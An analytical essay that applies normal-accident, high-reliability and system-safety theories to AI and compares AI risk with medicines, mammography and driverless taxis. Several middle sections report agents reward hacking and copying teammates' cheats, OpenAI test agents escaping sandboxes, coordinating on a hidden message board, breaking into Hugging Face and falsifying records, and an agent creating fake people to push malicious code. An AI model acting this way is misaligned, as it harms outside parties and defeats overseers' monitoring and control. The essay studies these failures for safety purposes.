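Perrow's theory of normal accidents treats only some accidents as unavoidable. He writes that failures of single components cause far more accidents than unforeseen combinations of failures do, and that people could prevent the single-component accidents. He does not count the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl disaster or the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in all of them. The theory therefore probably covers only some AI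 accidents.

Even a serious failure seldom becomes a catastrophe. The leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some condition for a disaster on that scale, such as a large population nearby. Perrow also found it reassuring that the computer failures caused by the date change in 2000 stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

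### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied to Perrow with high-reliability theory, which they based on studies of organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attribute these safety records to training, close attention to small failures, and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

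Perrow doubts that good organisation can solve the problem completely. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, people close to the equipment need the authority to act, because only they can make sense of an unexpected failure. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once.

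Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. By Perrow's account, Sagan found that high-reliability theory explained them less well. The organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to production pressure, rivalry between groups and "macho" values. But Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could equally be evidence of a robust system, because no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Every near miss includes both a failure and a success, so near misses can't easily show which theory is right.

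Leveson and colleagues are also sceptical of high-reliability theory. Its supporters picked organisations with good records and described what those organisations did, without checking whether others did the same and had accidents anyway. The organisations were also unusual. Their technology had changed slowly, and La Porte and a co-author wrote that the organisations' staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The aircraft carriers among them were operating in peacetime, so they could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences.

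AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. They don't understand the mechanisms inside their models, release new models every few months, and lose business if they wait. The aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers that Hendrycks and colleagues cite probably have habits worth copying, but their safety records are weak evidence that AI companies could be as safe.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

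Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both theories rely too much on the idea that accidents start with something breaking. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, which produced a brief signal in its sensors. Engineers expected this signal, but the software treated it as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as designed, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

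Reliability and safety are therefore different properties. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals on schedule every day while poisoning its neighbours. An AI agent that completes every task may be reliable but still unsafe, if it should have stopped partway through some of them.

Leveson treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, and holds that engineers can largely choose how complex and tightly coupled that system is. In air traffic control, for example, planners divide the airspace into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far apart, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because people designed it to be loosely coupled, so it is not evidence that good organisation can make a tightly coupled system safe.

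They consider backup components one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. It is usually better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one, or to make a dangerous action physically impossible. The sailor's power to call off a landing works well partly because it can only move the aircraft carrier to a safer state. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, halting an AI agent midway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than before.

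Perrow agrees that design matters. He wants society to abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or rebuild them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. The main obstacle is cost. Companies remove slack because it tends to make a system slower and less efficient. Perrow says Canada's reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. In his theory, accidents are therefore inevitable for a given design, but someone could have chosen a different design.

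### Is the theory testable?

Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems on his chart based partly on how often they had accidents. Someone who knows that air traffic control has few accidents may be tempted to conclude that it must be loosely coupled, and then look for evidence of that. If people classified systems this way, accident records couldn't disprove the theory.

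Leveson and colleagues think Perrow's theory fails. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet they have had few accidents for systems of that type. Mining is outside that group but has always been dangerous. This objection is only partly fair, since Perrow attributes most mining accidents to single components and never claimed to predict the total number of accidents. But this defence makes his theory harder to test, because researchers must decide which accidents are system accidents, and they can usually do this only once they know what went wrong.

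The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is harsher. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, leaves its main concepts ill-defined and is wrong in some crucial respects. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he questions even Perrow's original example. There is reason for doubt, because better management might have dealt with either the leak that had already happened at least twice or the hot pipe.

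Perrow's supporters can reply that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Investigators who find two faults after an accident blame those faults, but nobody visits the plants that had the same faults and no accident. Researchers would have to compare many plants to find out whether complexity and coupling add to the risk. Perrow mentions one such study, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which covered the petroleum industry and which he says supports the theory. The theory is therefore testable in principle, but only if researchers measure complexity and coupling before they count the accidents.

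### When the engineers are wrong

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into small panels with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets but believed none could grow to a dangerous length between inspections. On this plane, a row of tiny cracks suddenly joined into one long crack, and the straps could not stop it.

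This was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because one part failed from a familiar cause, metal fatigue. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that it was still unavoidable, because the engineers' false belief about cracks was reasonable given laboratory experiments and decades of experience. Tests can never cover everything that will happen in use, so even careful engineers will sometimes hold false beliefs, and they can't tell in advance which ones are false. Downer calls accidents that come from these limits of knowledge "epistemic accidents".

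| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unforeseen combination of small failures | A reasonable but false belief about the technology |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Hardly ever | Probably, unless engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn from it | Very little | Something new about the technology |

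The Aloha accident is not a clear-cut example of Downer's theory. The official investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, so better inspections might have prevented the accident.

Epistemic accidents seem more worrying for AI than normal accidents, at least for models that work alone. AI is highly innovative, and its developers know far less about their models than Boeing knew about metals. Before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, a developer could reasonably have believed that doing so would affect only the code the models wrote. A false belief like this can cause the same failure in every copy of a model at once. But engineers can learn from epistemic accidents, and a developer who finds the flaw can correct it in every copy.

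### Where AI systems fit

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. The AI systems are opaque, and those that trade shares or defend computer networks act too fast for people to stop them. Software that monitors an AI system adds complexity and may lead people to trust the system too much. Maas also worries that people can't learn from near misses if they don't know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system. Jones and colleagues partly address this worry with their forecasts, which use a model's probability of giving a harmful answer to measure how close it came to giving one.

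Maas makes an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly. A court that uses software to advise on sentences has time to notice an error, even if the software is as opaque as a trading program.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classify the AI of that time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected coupling to tighten as companies combined models, and argued that a normal accident would eventually happen. They cite Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had described, though Perrow says it was avoidable. They also say that AI differs from nuclear power in ways that increase the risk, because almost anyone can get hold of a model and models work properly only part of the time.

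The two papers differ about coupling mainly because they have different uses of AI in mind. A model's opacity goes with it everywhere, but coupling depends on what people connect it to. The same model can therefore occupy different places on Perrow's grid:

| System | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Complex | Loose | A person reads each answer and can ignore it |
| Coding agent that works on a private copy | Complex | Loose | Someone can review or discard its changes |
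| Coding agent with access to live systems | Complex | Tight | Its changes take effect at once |
| Network of agents that use one another's work | Very complex | Tight, unless something holds the work back | One agent's output is another's input within seconds |

How tightly a coding agent is coupled depends on the permissions its owner gives it, which supports Leveson's view that coupling is a choice. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This helps only if the user has the time and knowledge to judge the action, and a user asked to approve 200 actions a day will probably approve them all.

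*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the view that disasters are freak results of complexity. In the cases it examines, people usually knew about the danger beforehand but did not act on it because of deadlines, profits or a culture that discouraged bad news. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's own tests showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose.

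Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies, which rush releases and treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also draws lessons for AI from Leveson's field. If Kroll and colleagues are right, many AI accidents will be avoidable even though the models are black boxes. However, their evidence comes from famous disasters, where investigators looked for ignored warnings. It doesn't show how often people ignored similar warnings and nothing happened.

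Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow and Leveson that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. They accuse AI companies of relying on model tests and filters, which test or repair individual components. This approach may miss little in a single chatbot but could miss a great deal in a network of agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much tests of single agents can miss. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests for checking its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code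 that failed, or by stopping and reporting the problem. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, an automatic label said whether the system had accepted each piece of code, and the system accepted anything that passed the visible tests. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These are some of its results:

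| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Suppose a company tests this model alone and then runs a team of 16 copies. At the 7% rate, about one copy would cheat if they all acted independently. But if the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 agents see it, the company can expect about 14 of them to cheat in the next round. The test accurately measured how often the model cheats alone, but not how often it cheats after seeing another agent's cheat accepted.

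Part of the cause was a single sentence in the team instructions, which said, truthfully, that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced this to that sentence. It did not permit cheating, but when agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

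Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid told one agent in each network to cheat, and 64 others always submitted honest code. No code carried an "accepted" label. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the remaining agents were cheating three rounds after cheating first became visible. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% did so after seeing six honest teammates fail.

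The results also depended on the model. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. One model's good result may therefore not carry over to another model or task.

The experiments support Perrow's claim that interactions can produce failures that no part shows by itself, but they give less support to the idea that such failures are unpredictable. Vaid measured the rates of cheating by testing agents in teams, and identified several of the causes. Such tests predict failure rates for a whole system, using the same methods as tests of a single model.

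Vaid's results also suggest ways to loosen the coupling. When Vaid gave the agents in the networks a new problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In smaller teams, a warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a cheat marked as approved.

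In most of the experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show how far a violation can spread once it starts, but not how often agents start one in ordinary work. The cheating also harmed nobody, so the results don't show how much damage would follow.

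## What do the agent accidents of July 2026 show?

Vaid's agents worked on invented problems, but in July 2026 agents under test at two organisations acted against real companies and people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days after OpenAI admitted this, agents at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, tried to get malicious code into public software. Nobody had told the agents to do either. OpenAI and AISI have both published detailed accounts, so we can examine the causes and consider whether anyone could have foreseen them.

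### From a note in May to a break-in in July

While it trains and tests agents, OpenAI runs them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In the spring of 2026, many of these agents had no permission to use the internet or to contact one another. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task is impossible without the internet tries to get online and fails |
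| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note on a shared internal server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents get online without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuild it |
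| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in software the sandboxes relied on. At Hugging Face, they ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server to control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did, because the alert on 19 July came from agent activity inside its own network, and that activity had played no part in the break-in.

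*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. An unreleased research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

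### Why the agents did it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

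Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but some had read the paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found the text. OpenAI's version had no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the check they had assumed. An early Fortune report, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

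This mistake shows that knowing agents' goal may help little with case prediction. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to get a high score and already had the answers would have expected them to submit the answers and stop.

This kind of cheating is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI found that training had encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating and tampering became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

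OpenAI also trains some models to work in teams through an official messaging tool. It thinks the agents generalised from this and began to look for teammates even when they didn't have the tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

Once the agents had a message board, they adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not attack a real company, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

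Some of these explanations have better support than others. OpenAI is the only source for what happened in training, because it left that out of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The two accounts differ on at least one point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all of these looked like small trials. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs.

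### Warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. A team saw the message board in late May, the staff on call learned of it on 27 June, and the crash in early July led to a full security response. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. They repaired the server and restarted the tests, and agents were back online within a day. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

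OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning and flagged suspicious plans. It used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system is a revised and expanded version of the old one, so the claim doesn't show exactly how well the July monitors would have done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had dismissed one two weeks before the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

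The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The argument from opacity works only if rate predictions like this are impossible, although OpenAI made this one only after the accidents. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents can recruit one another. If 1,000 agents would have attacked without the safeguards, about ten would still attack with them, and any of those could start a new message board.

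### The British test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It created several fake people to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was strictly a near miss. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this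 depended on people being vigilant.

The staff had made several assumptions that turned out to be wrong:

- They gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".
- They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed telling.
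- They relied on general security monitoring, which caught the agents only after they had acted.

As at OpenAI, some of the agents had tasks that looked impossible. Mistakes in the instructions led them to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. But this can't fully explain why agents went beyond those limits, because others did so even though they had everything they needed.

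It is also unclear whether the agents thought they were dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code, was probably "genuinely real". But the same agent apparently concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

In its first report, AISI was not yet certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and on the case's lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

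### Is 10 in 122 a failure rate?

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. But AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

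If four of the ten agents would have behaved well without finding the earlier agent's messages, then only 6 in 122, or 5%, went wrong by themselves. If AISI had let the exercise continue for another week, more agents might have found the messages and the overall rate might have risen. Because the overall rate depends on how many runs came before, it cannot predict how often the next agent will misbehave.

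The overall figure also combines models with different rates. Mythos 5 acted without permission in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models never did, but they had only about nine runs each. At 95% confidence, nine runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

### Which causes could people have foreseen?

Few of the causes were a complete surprise.

| Cause | Could people have foreseen it? |
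|---|---|
| Agents cheat on hard tasks | Already known. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade |
| Some tasks may have no solution | Foreseeable. OpenAI's own results showed that no model had solved 198 of them |
| Training rewarded cheating | Foreseeable, but OpenAI found these cases only when it searched old records |
| The sandbox software had unknown flaws | The particular flaws, no. That complex software has some, yes |
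| Separate agents found ways to communicate | Not obvious in April, but an OpenAI team knew by late May |
| Hundreds of agents organised a joint attack | Probably not in this form |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during OpenAI's tests | Already known, since OpenAI had decided where to use its monitors |
| OpenAI staff let the tests continue after warnings | Foreseeable but ignored |
| AISI's agents had open internet access | Foreseeable. AISI knew about the risk and had accepted it |
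| An agent used fake people to deceive a real one | Partly. AISI did not expect anything so severe |

AISI had recent reasons for concern. In March, it introduced a test of whether agents can escape sandboxes, and on 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI disclosed its own accident the same day, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. Willison (2026) introduced AISI's news with "It happened again." However, OpenAI did not reveal until August how its agents had worked together, so AISI had less reason to expect its own agents to cooperate.

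The table was compiled with hindsight, which makes the alert of 27 June look damning. A fair judgement of the staff on call would depend on how many similar alerts they had correctly dismissed. The late-May observation is harder to excuse, because agents meant to be isolated had contacted one another and gone online.

### A normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's theory to the break-in. It argues that such failures are essentially inevitable in complex technology, and that society should even welcome them while they are small, because people learn from them.

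Its model is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, only wanted to measure the size of the network when he released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. A bug made it spread so fast that it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet. Experts who mostly did not know one another worked out a defence overnight. Within weeks, the episode led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took more than 15 years, because the teams had to learn to trust one another.

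The comparison is good in one respect, since both accidents showed what a deliberate attacker could do while causing relatively little harm. But experts could analyze the worm's code line by line and find the bug. Nobody could do that with OpenAI's research model, so Wijk and colleagues had to work from what the agents had written.

The break-in only partly fits Perrow's theory. It involved an unplanned combination of impossible tasks, a shared server, unknown flaws and agents trained for teamwork. The final stage was also tightly coupled, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. But more than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to step in. OpenAI missed warnings during the accident, so the standard that led Perrow to exclude Chernobyl probably excludes this accident too.

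Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable but false belief, seems to fit better. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. AISI had likewise worked with models that did not use open internet access against strangers. Both organizations based their beliefs on older models, and the newer ones made those beliefs false. How reasonable the beliefs still were by July is debatable, particularly at OpenAI, where staff had seen agents get online in May.

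### Or an expected one?

The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, takes nearly the opposite view from the Foundation for American Innovation. In April and June 2025, it ran exercises in which participants dealt with an imagined loss of control at an AI company. It concluded that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. Fortune reports that researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that people often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

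IST points out that the OpenAI and AISI cases, and some similar ones at Anthropic, shared three conditions. Testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Anyone could have checked for these conditions beforehand without understanding the models. But IST used its exercises to predict only that this type of accident was likely, not which company would have one, when, or how often. Calling the accidents "expected" is therefore a weaker claim than predicting their rate.

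Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* offers some evidence that the test conditions contributed to the accidents. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected it to the real internet. This led to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and Claude found no other case as severe. Claude may have missed some cases, but the result suggests that such behaviour was rare outside the faulty set-up.

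Other writers disagree about whether the main problem was the model or the systems it ran in. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the break-in a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the model's aims mattered less than the systems around it. Haldar objects to accounts that describe the agents as a civilisation and would prefer accounts closer to an air crash report. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the break-in as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* describes the break-in as a failure of both alignment and containment, and argues that engineers can test for many such failures as they would in any other system.

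These readings are compatible. The agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if training had not encouraged them to cheat, and they could not have done so if the sandbox had contained them. A company can prevent the accident by fixing either the training or the sandbox, but relying on only one would be unwise.

### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, later listed five things that the evidence had overturned:

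- **Scale.** Cotra had imagined a few agents, not 1,200.
- **Messages.** Cotra had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. The main message board alone held tens of thousands of messages.
- **Motive.** Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, which they already had.
- **Cooperation.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
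- **Concealment.** Agents put great effort into changing the records of what they had done, in order to fool the automated scorer.

Cotra has studied the risks of advanced AI for years, so the list is good evidence that even experts could not predict the form of this accident. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the accident, because Cotra was comparing the facts with a guess based on a few public reports, while some OpenAI staff had known about the message board since May. People also could have seen the danger without foreseeing all five items on the list, since agents that were supposed to be isolated had already reached one another and the internet.

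### How much does opacity explain?

The model's opacity best explains why the agents tried to break in at all. OpenAI wanted a persistent model that worked well in teams, but the model also tampered with its surroundings and cooperated with unknown agents. Nobody chose those tendencies or could have found them by inspecting the model's parameters. If OpenAI had fully understood the model, it could have found them before it restarted the tests on 7 July.

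But it was easier to find them by searching the agents' written reasoning. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI discovered how common it had become when it searched afterwards. Written reasoning can leave out a great deal, though, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

The agents succeeded mostly because of ordinary failures of engineering and organisation. The software around the sandboxes had flaws, the monitors were not running, and people who knew about the message board did not tell those who could have acted on it. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until they understood what the agents were doing, the July break-in would not have happened, even if the model had been just as opaque. A similar accident might still have happened later, with another model and another flaw.

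Opacity also makes it hard to tell what AISI's agents believed. One of them continued its attack even after reasoning that GitHub was probably real. But AISI could have prevented this without knowing why the agent continued. AISI says it already uses fine-grained limits on network access in all its other evaluations, and such limits could have kept the agents away from GitHub's users.

Two cases cannot show what share of AI accidents are this preventable, especially since both became known because agents had reached outside systems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites Greenblatt's point that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. The public record may therefore omit many accidents, including any that gave no warning.

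## Can accidents be kept rare without understanding the model?

OpenAI and AISI could have prevented the July accidents without finding out why their agents attacked anyone. People already rely on several other technologies that are safe enough for everyday use, even though nobody fully understands how they work or nobody can predict what they will do in a particular case.

### Medicines and mammograms

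Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Researchers still disagree about how paracetamol works. Regulators approve a medicine if trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, even if the manufacturer can't explain how it works. Grace and colleagues list drug development as an objection to their own argument about black boxes.

Doctors can use a clinical trial to predict roughly how many strokes a medicine will prevent, even though they can't tell which patients would have had one without it. Researchers randomly give patients either the medicine or a dummy pill. If 30 in 1,000 patients on the medicine have a stroke, compared with 50 in 1,000 on the dummy pill, the medicine probably prevents about 20 strokes per 1,000 patients.

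Drug trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it by then. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a medicine.

A Swedish trial tested an AI system in much the same way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared standard and AI-supported breast screening in 105,934 randomly assigned women. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. Researchers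 judged the system by its results, without anyone having to explain how it arrived at a score.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row was the trial's main measure, because it counts the cancers that screening failed to catch. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with normal screening. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So AI-supported screening passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces these cancers.

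The improvement in the first row also needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while the number it missed fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Still, radiologists got this result with 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

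### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer crashes. That works out to about 185 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

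For the comparison, Waymo multiplies human drivers' crash rate on surface streets, which excludes motorways, by the distance its taxis have driven. Its count of its own taxis' crashes includes those that were someone else's fault. Waymo has an interest in the result, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that the company sends its crash data to federal authorities.

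The figures have been remarkably steady. Waymo had published a similar comparison when its taxis had driven 56.7 million miles:

| Crashes that injured | After 56.7 million miles | After 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Cyclists | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclists | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The second column includes the miles in the first, which make up only about a fifth of its total. A forecast based on the early figures would have been nearly right, even if the forecaster couldn't predict any individual crash. Rate predictions can therefore work for an AI system on real streets.

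They work less well for the worst crashes. There are about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so average drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles. That is too few to measure a difference in death rates with any precision. Quartz also notes that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures are little evidence of how safely they would drive on a snowy mountain pass.

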